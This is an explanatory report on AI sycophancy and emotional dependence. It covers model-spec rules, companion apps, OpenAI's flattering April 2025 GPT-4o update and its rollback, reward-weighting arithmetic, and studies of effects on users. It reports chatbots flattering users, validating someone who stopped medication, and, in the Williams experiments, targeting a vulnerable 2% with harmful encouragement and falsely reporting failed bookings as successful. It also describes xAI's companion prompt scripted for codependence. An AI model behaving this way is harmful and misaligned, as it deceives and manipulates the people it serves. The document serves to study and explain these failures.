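OpenAI also left the tone it wanted open to interpretation. The spec's default was a colleague who does not assume familiarity or closeness unless someone asks for it, and who never pretends to have feelings. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) summarized the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". A colleague can be all of these things, but a trainer who rewards warmth will produce a different chatbot from one who rewards professional distance, and each could cite the same document.

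### Rules that developers cannot switch off

In May 2025, after the April update, OpenAI broadened its definition of sycophancy to include answers that validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions or reinforced negative emotions, and it linked these to mental health and emotional reliance. A model can do all of this without getting any facts wrong, so the February rule on facts and criticism was too narrow.

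The September 2025 version of the spec added a section called "No other objectives", which forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI or to steer users toward paid plans against their interests. OpenAI placed it at the root level, the spec's highest, which no developer or user can override. The section does not mention time spent in the product among the forbidden aims, although OpenAI has since described it as a commitment against optimizing for "non-beneficial time-on-site".

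The spec's text governs only what a model may aim at in a conversation. A model could follow it perfectly and still have a clingy manner if OpenAI had chosen that version because users returned to it more often, since the objective would then have been the company's rather than the model's. The later commitment covers the company's intentions, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it without seeing how the company weighs its signals.

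On October 27, 2025, OpenAI added "Respect real-world ties", the rule that most directly addresses relational harm. It forbids any kind of relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones. This is also a root-level rule, so at least on paper it applies to companion apps built on OpenAI's models. The model may not flirt or encourage undue closeness on its own initiative.

The examples are more useful than the principle. When a user says their friends never understand them and they might stop talking to all of them, the model should say that a short break can be fine, warn that cutting everyone off could leave them lonelier, and ask whether they have told their friends how they feel. It must not suggest that they focus on their relationship with the chatbot. If a user is developing romantic feelings for it, the model should say that this is okay as long as the feelings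 don't lead them to withdraw from the rest of life. That user may be badly placed to judge whether they are withdrawing, but a colder answer might send them to another app.

The same update extended the section on self-harm to delusions and mania. In OpenAI's examples, the right response depends on how distressed the user seems. If someone remarks that newscasters can read their thoughts, the model should acknowledge the impression, raise the possibility of coincidence and ask about times when it didn't happen. If the person adds that this is starting to stress them, that answer is no longer enough, and the model should suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust. In a third case, a user who hasn't slept for two nights wants a flight to Iceland to connect "the final dots", and the model would violate the spec by listing cheap flights.

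This is a large change from the flat-Earth example of 2024. It still relies on the model detecting the signs, and each example is a single message and reply, although delusions often build over weeks.

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. The principles, which had no equivalent for adult users, gave stronger encouragement to involve parents and other trusted adults. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* includes romantic role-play among the areas that need extra care. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, wrote that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with human contact. The August 2026 version of the spec appeared on the same day as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced a separate experience in which OpenAI automatically places users if its system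 estimates that they are under 18.

### What it takes to enforce a rule

OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was just over ten weeks old when the company released the flattering update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the spec already contained the instruction explicitly. The rule failed partly because of how OpenAI taught it. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it starts from the spec's principles and also uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models to apply them. This works well for a rule on clear formatting, but it is a problem for a rule against pleasing people too much, because the people being pleased are the ones who rate the responses.

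To turn the spec's rule "Respect real-world ties" into a test that could block a launch, OpenAI would need a set of conversations with lonely or angry users, a written standard for what counts as failure, and a grader that applies the standard consistently. The examples in the spec help with the conversations and the standard. OpenAI would also have to set a maximum failure rate and give someone the authority to hold the model back if it exceeds that rate.

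In February 2025, OpenAI published a first set of prompts meant to test how well models follow each principle in its model spec. If the set matched that description, it should have covered the new rule on sycophancy. Yet the company said in May that none of its pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Most likely, researchers used the prompts to chart progress, and nobody had made them part of the release process.

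*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a fuller version with 596 prompts on 225 clauses of the spec, each with a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking reads the spec, the conversation and the note, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87%.

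Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations come up. GPT-4o was also graded on rules that OpenAI wrote after training it. Two other limitations matter more for relational harm. There are fewer than three prompts per clause, so a model could fail badly on users' relationships with little effect on its total score. Every prompt is also a short conversation, and Guo and Wolfe list longer ones as future work. The top-scoring model was the grader, which is a slight concern, although people checked the notes it relied on.

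These tests improve on having a rule without checking whether models follow it. But Guo and Wolfe present them as a complement to the safety tests that inform release decisions, and don't give a minimum score that a model must reach before OpenAI releases it.

### Claude's character as alignment work

From the start, Anthropic treated its chatbot's personality as part of alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, and not as a product feature. It introduced "character training" with the Claude 3 models in 2024 and argued for this approach that June in a post, *Claude's Character*.

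Anthropic staff wrote a list of traits. The model then generated user messages relevant to each trait, wrote several answers to each message and ranked the answers by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic trained a second model on those rankings and used it to provide the reward signal. Researchers watched how each trait changed the model's behavior, but they didn't use users' ratings at this stage. The method therefore avoids one way that training on approval can teach a model to flatter. Other stages of Claude's training did use human preferences, so they could still have taught it to flatter.

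One of the traits was to be warm with people while making clear that Claude is an AI that can't form deep or lasting feelings for them, and that they shouldn't see the relationship as more than it is. Anthropic also wrote that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a character flaw in a model. OpenAI published its "Be engaging" section eight months later and its rule on real-world ties sixteen months later.

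The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 says more about reliance. It says Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to depend on it when that isn't in their real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as someone might who wants working code and has no wish to learn programming. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but it should also care whether they have other people to turn to. This standard describes healthy engagement better than a return rate does, but it would be much harder to measure.

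Anthropic's rule is weaker in one respect, because Claude has to weigh reliance against other considerations. The constitution's short list of absolute limits covers matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but not relational harm. OpenAI, at least nominally, let no one override its rule on human relationships.

It is harder to show that Anthropic's arrangement produced better results. A 2023 study by the company's own researchers, done before character training, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including two versions of Claude. But in 2025, well after character training was introduced, programmers were complaining that Claude kept telling them they were absolutely right, sometimes when they hadn't made a claim. Anthropic also earns much of its money from businesses, which gain little from a chatbot that their staff use compulsively. If Claude does cause less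 dependence, that may be due as much to its customers as to how the company is organized.

### Companies that sell the persona

Attachment to a persona is close to being Character.AI's product. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company after leaving Google, and it lets users write characters for other people to talk to, each with a greeting, a description and sample dialogue. This divides responsibility in an unusual way, because the company trains the model and decides what to filter, while an amateur, possibly a teenager, decides whether a character is patient or possessive. A spec like OpenAI's would be difficult to apply, because a user may have deliberately written a character as a jealous boyfriend.

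Character.AI's published measures have therefore mostly not changed how its characters talk. In October 2024, as it faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death, the company announced a notice for users who had spent an hour on the platform and a more prominent reminder that the characters are not real people. In November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with characters. The age limit is a serious restriction, and the company must have lost users because of it. The reminder is less promising, given the evidence Weidinger and colleagues cited in 2021 that people respond socially to human-like chatbots even when they know the chatbots aren't human.

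xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, designed its companions itself. In July 2025 it added animated characters to its Grok app, among them Ani, a flirtatious young woman in the style of Japanese animation. Users extracted the system prompt behind the character, and press reports reproduced it. The prompt had the model play a girlfriend who is wildly in love, extremely jealous and in a codependent relationship with the user. The app also kept a score of Ani's affection, which rose as the user pleased the character and unlocked more intimate behavior.

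Nearly every element of that design would break OpenAI's later rule on real-world ties. xAI wrote codependence into the instructions, so a badly weighted reward signal isn't needed to explain users' dependence. The design's defenders could say that adults know they are playing a game, and many surely do. The risk framework xAI published the following month covers malicious use and loss of control, neither of which includes a companion that behaves as its designers intended.

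## How GPT-4o was trained to flatter, passed review and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, then withdrew it within days. The company does not seem to have intended the flattery. It had changed how it scored the model's answers in training, and those answers became more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it.

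### How a small change in weights can reward flattery

The example of the weak business plan showed that putting more weight on user approval can make flattery outscore candor. A formula shows exactly where that happens. Suppose a lab combines a primary score for what it wants from an answer, such as accuracy and helpfulness, with a user-approval score that predicts whether the user will like it. If *w* is the share of the weight on approval, the total reward is:

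*R* = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × user-approval score

In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether to give up a steady job to sell candles. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

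Training shifts the probability of each answer rather than always choosing the one with the higher score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of the standard method, which rewards a model for high scores but penalizes it for moving too far from its starting point. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(β*R*), where *R* is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors high scores. The table applies this formula to a model that initially gives the two answers equally often, with β set to 50.

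| Weight on approval (*w*) | Frank answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 62% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 98% |

The change would be less abrupt across millions of prompts, because each has its own tipping point. But a modest adjustment could still make a model much more flattering.

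Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Roughly, training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often when the replies that agree tend to score highest. If the model almost never agrees with a given falsehood to begin with, training has little to amplify.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the team had a model write several replies to these prompts and kept the top-scoring one, the selected replies became more sycophantic as the number of replies grew. On the other prompts, they became more truthful. The experiment covers only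 questions with a right answer, and OpenAI's own reward models may behave differently.

### What raters prefer

The candle example depends on people approving of flattery more than frankness. The best-known evidence for this is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the team used these features to predict people's choices. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful replies.

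The team then tested Claude 2's preference model, which had learned to predict such choices and supplied the reward signal in training. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with one reply that agreed with the user and others that corrected the mistake. It scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts for how convincing it was.

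Optimizing for the preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the preference model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was sycophantic even before reinforcement learning, so human approval can't fully explain it.

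The models in that study are now very old, but Meta researchers returned to the question in October 2026 in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026). They argue that agreement isn't always sycophantic, since a user who is right should be told so. They graded replies in three datasets of human preferences. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest when agreement was appropriate.

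These results weaken the idea that people always reward flattery. But when people in Chatbot Arena made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap in favor of agreeable replies was 23.4 points, which is more worrying for a product like ChatGPT. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. The man who decided that his brother was jealous may have been making this kind of claim.

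To explain this, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, because that person may believe a mistaken claim in the prompt. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs-up. The datasets also differ in other ways, so comparing them isn't a clean test of the conjecture.

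### What happens when users supply the reward

Paid raters usually don't tell a model about their personal lives, but users may tell it about their drinking or their divorce. Training on users' approval can therefore teach a model to treat some people differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other AI models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team trained the Llama model on this feedback, collected more and repeated the process.

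In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. In another, a chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot encouraged users' harmful wishes and the booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through.

The team then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from the information it had about them, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers had described the 2% as gullible or overdependent, but the chatbot also learned to target them without that description.

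Standard tests often missed the change. Several of the manipulative models scored no worse than before training on the sycophancy tests published by Sharma and colleagues. Filtering the training data could also backfire. When the team used another AI model to remove harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its failures but learned to talk users out of their trips.

Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, whom they deliberately made easy to exploit. Their experiments show that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products. They argue, reasonably, that the danger doesn't depend on most users being exploitable, because a small minority was enough to produce manipulation in the experiments.

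Meta has tested a similar reward formula on real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the Meta AI chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, plus a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance that a user would react to a message with a heart. Meta applied each score to its own set of prompts, so the arithmetic isn't exactly the same as in the candle example. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28%. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

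The chatbot became more cheerful, and heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, so the version with the largest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

The team had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A lab can therefore end up training for retention without using it as a reward signal.

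Another Meta team, which makes the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-ups. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CharacterFlywheel* that users tend to click at the end of a chat, when flattery and pleasantries are common, and that this pattern reproduced "the sycophancy issue identified in ChatGPT". The team used users' signals only to help rank candidate replies for the training data. It still aimed to increase engagement, and its best versions raised one measure of it by up to 19.4%.

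### From the rollout to the rollback

OpenAI's April update combined changes to how GPT-4o used feedback, memory and more recent data. One change was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, was surprised that OpenAI apparently hadn't trained on these ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But the company's first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, had described such signals as a normal part of its training, so it isn't clear exactly what was new.

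Staff came to call one of the engineers' candidates HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in A/B tests preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI began releasing HH on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Complaints began immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's brief describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

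OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update. Altman wrote that day that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which OpenAI said removed much of the harm. But a new prompt could only partly fix the problem. The Decoder (2025) cites former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin's point that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in its weights and a company can't just switch it off.

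On Monday, April 28, staff gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version. The process took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. According to a post by Altman, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, the rollback was complete for free users by Tuesday and paying users would follow. OpenAI published its first explanation on Tuesday and a much longer one on Friday, May 2.

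OpenAI wrote in the second post that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the formula, this corresponds to a larger *w*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published the weights, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

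OpenAI also said that each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. The candle example shows how such changes could still produce flattery when combined. If *w* rises from 0.1 to 0.2, it stays below the tipping point of 0.29, and the flattering answer still loses. A second change, perhaps better memory, might make the flattering answer seem more relevant to the user and raise its primary score from 0.6 to 0.7. That lowers the tipping point to about 0.17, but the flattering answer would still lose if *w* were 0.1. With both changes, *w* is above the tipping point, and the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72. OpenAI has not said that its changes combined in this way.

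OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. Altman had just called GG, among other versions, sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it because an older model would have been worse at math, science and coding. On May 2, OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced responses", which may have been true compared with HH.

### What each review step could see

HH had passed through four kinds of review, and only the least formal one produced a warning.

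| Review step | What it measured | What it showed about HH | Could it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behavior | OpenAI doesn't call them blocking, though weaker candidates dropped out |
| Expert spot checks | How the model seemed to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off | Only if decision-makers chose to act on the warning |
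| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | HH was among the top-scoring candidates | Yes, for the harms that the blocking tests covered |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage | Users preferred HH and came back more often | A poor result could count against a model, and here a good one decided the matter |

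OpenAI's offline evaluations already included personality, but the company had no test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues had made theirs public in 2023. Those tests might well have caught HH's open flattery, even if they missed some of the targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

The safety evaluations worked for the harms they covered. Tests for malicious use did not cover a user asking about a cereal cafe, and the capability framework did not apply to a change of personality alone. The case of a user who has stopped taking medication and hears voices is closer to the health questions that OpenAI did test, but the company has not said whether those tests included anyone with delusions.

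The A/B test had a more basic flaw, because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used to train it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in the test, so the test was poorly suited to catching flattery, the problem that the new reward signal was most likely to cause. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that the rate of heart reactions their model predicted closely tracked the real rate across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. They recommended using the prediction in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mainly measured a positive tone.

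Nie and colleagues found that their reward model scored one new version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but users' engagement with the new version stagnated or fell. They now treat such a high rate as a sign that the model has learned to exploit the scoring. OpenAI could similarly have asked why users liked HH so much.

A commenter quoted by Fortune suggested that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons but become annoying when they are everywhere. This is plausible but doesn't fully explain the failure, because HH's test users were also more likely to come back each day. A longer A/B test that measured only approval and usage might have made HH look even better.

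Accounts of the spot checks differ somewhat. In its post, OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test result. In that case, OpenAI had people who could recognize the problem but no procedure requiring anyone to resolve it before launch.

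OpenAI acknowledged that it had faced a choice between good test results and the subjective doubts of some experts, and it went with the test results. Waiting would have done little harm, because HH was an improvement to a product that already worked. Staff could have spent a few days writing prompts to test for what made the testers uneasy and measuring how often HH failed. The decision wasn't absurd, since a company that stopped a release over every vague misgiving would seldom release anything, and staff can dislike a new tone merely because they are used to the old one. Nick Turley was overseeing the update, but OpenAI has not said who made the final decision.

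### What OpenAI promised

The most important promise in OpenAI's second post was to treat behavior issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, as the company already did with other safety risks. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this rule, the doubts about HH could have been enough to block its launch.

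OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to spot checks. It planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests and to check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec. Volunteers would try an early "alpha" version before some launches. The company admitted it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce future updates and explain their known limitations. It said people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become a larger part of its safety work.

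Testing early versions with volunteers might not catch flattery, because the volunteers are probably enthusiasts and could easily like a flattering model as much as the A/B testers did. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but it would help less with someone who has talked only to the model for six months and is still very satisfied.

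OpenAI's promise to block launches was also vague. The company didn't specify a maximum failure rate or who could stop a launch. Its examples of problems that would block a launch left out emotional reliance, and the only tests it specifically committed to adding were for sycophancy.

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that outside experts saw no easy fix for AI that is too eager to please. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, said a full solution would require more substantial changes in how companies develop and train models. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had still not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification.

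### Whether the quick rollback vindicates the process

In OpenAI's defense, it began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout, then published an unusually frank account of its mistake. Willison, who had called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin", was delighted with this second one and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its tests over the vibe checks. Much of what outsiders know about the review comes from OpenAI's admissions, and companies would have less reason to make such admissions if critics gave them no credit.

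An outage is a limited comparison, because flattery can be harder to notice. Everyone notices when a service goes down, and HH was almost as conspicuous because it flattered people about everything and they posted the results online. A chatbot that encouraged only its most vulnerable users, like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation, would give most people nothing to complain about, and some of the vulnerable users might be very pleased with it. If 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time were vulnerable, that would be 10 million people.

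A rollback also can't undo past conversations. Georgetown Law asked whether and how OpenAI had told users that they had received the kind of replies the company itself linked to mental health risks. A public blog post is unlikely to reach someone who was told that weekend that they were right to stop their medication.

OpenAI's decision to restore GG is the strongest reason to doubt that the company had solved the problem. GG had been in use for about four weeks, and the puzzling emails from users to Altman had begun in March. Restoring GG made sense as an emergency measure, since HH was worse and the company needed a replacement it knew would work, but it is harder to defend as a lasting solution. Altman promised further fixes to the model's personality, yet GPT-4o remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that throughout that spring and summer, ChatGPT continued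 to act as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people, who used it for hours every day.

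## What the evidence shows about effects on users

Nobody knows how many people GPT-4o harmed before OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. Experiments can show that a chatbot caused a change in people, but the published ones are short, and no ethical experiment can set out to cause a crisis. Usage data cover far more people but don't show how they would have fared without the chatbot. Reporters and families have described the worst outcomes in detail, but these accounts can't show how common such outcomes are and seldom establish whether the chatbot caused them.

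### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In March 2025, a month before the flattering update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial of how daily conversations with ChatGPT affect people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three kinds of topic, for nine conditions in all.

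The versions were ordinary text chat, a neutral, professional voice mode, and a voice mode the team instructed to be more expressive and emotionally responsive. Some participants could talk about anything. Others got a new prompt each day, either a personal one, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology.

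The team used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness (how isolated a person feels), socialization (how much contact they have with family, friends and others), emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). Participants began the trial moderately lonely, averaging 2.22 on a scale of 1 to 4. After a week of use, they had little emotional dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5.

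Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those who used either voice mode ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The regression coefficients for loneliness were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one, and for dependence they were −0.07 and −0.11. The differences are small, but it is surprising that the most emotionally engaging version was associated with the least dependence. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness (0.03) and slightly less dependence (−0.06) than open-ended chat. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that a warmer voice or a more intimate subject makes people dependent, at least at about five minutes a day.

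Even the comparison between voices is not purely randomized, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long each person talked, which depended partly on the version of the chatbot. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. If a voice does harm by keeping people talking, adjusting for talking time removes some of that harm from the result.

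In the best-known finding, participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But the researchers did not randomize how long people talked, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier scores, which helps account for people who were lonelier to begin with. This adjustment doesn't account for changes during the month, such as a breakup in the second week that led a participant both to talk to ChatGPT more and to finish the month lonelier.

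Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

The trial also had little chance of catching rare or extreme harm. Its heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, far less than the three hours a night that the man in the earlier example spent in the chat. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. At that rate, a group of 981 would include one or two such people. No condition made the chatbot more or less flattering, so the trial can't measure the effects of flattery.

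### Heavy users of voice mode

A linked study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), compared a random sample of existing users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. A November 2024 survey of both groups received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users.

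Both groups gave broadly similar answers, but power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend or preferred it to face-to-face conversation. However, the survey was optional and appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although voice mode had started out on phones, so it may well have missed some of the most attached users.

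Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, pet names and affectionate language. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. In release testing, an A/B test that reports averages could therefore look fine even if that small group got worse.

### What flattering advice does to people in a quarrel

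Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Their 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the published version added a third, for a total of 2,405.

The team first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every selected post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, so GPT-4o was not an isolated case.

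In the experiments, participants got replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their side of a conflict. They then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table gives the difference between the two groups' ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
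|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply in a friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| A real conflict from the participant's past, discussed in an eight-turn live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

These effects are substantial for a single exchange. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, just as the invented chatbot never asked how the brother saw the loan.

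Neither the tone of the reply nor telling people that an AI had written it made a significant difference to these judgments. Participants also rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to use the flattering model again. A company that used an A/B test of approval and return visits to choose between the models would therefore have chosen the one that left people less willing to apologize.

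The study had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval, so it can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of being told off. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. Cheng and colleagues explain in the preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. The imagined dilemmas did come with a verdict from the forum, but people find it easier to change their minds about a quarrel that isn't theirs.

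The team also measured only what people said immediately afterward, not whether they later made up with anyone. The "dependence" in the title mostly means trust in the model and willingness to use it again, which is very different from emotional reliance. But these experiments provide much stronger evidence than the four-week trial that flattery itself changes how people judge their own conflicts. The effects also held across participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, so they are not confined to people who were already vulnerable.

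### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The table shows those percentages as numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
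| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

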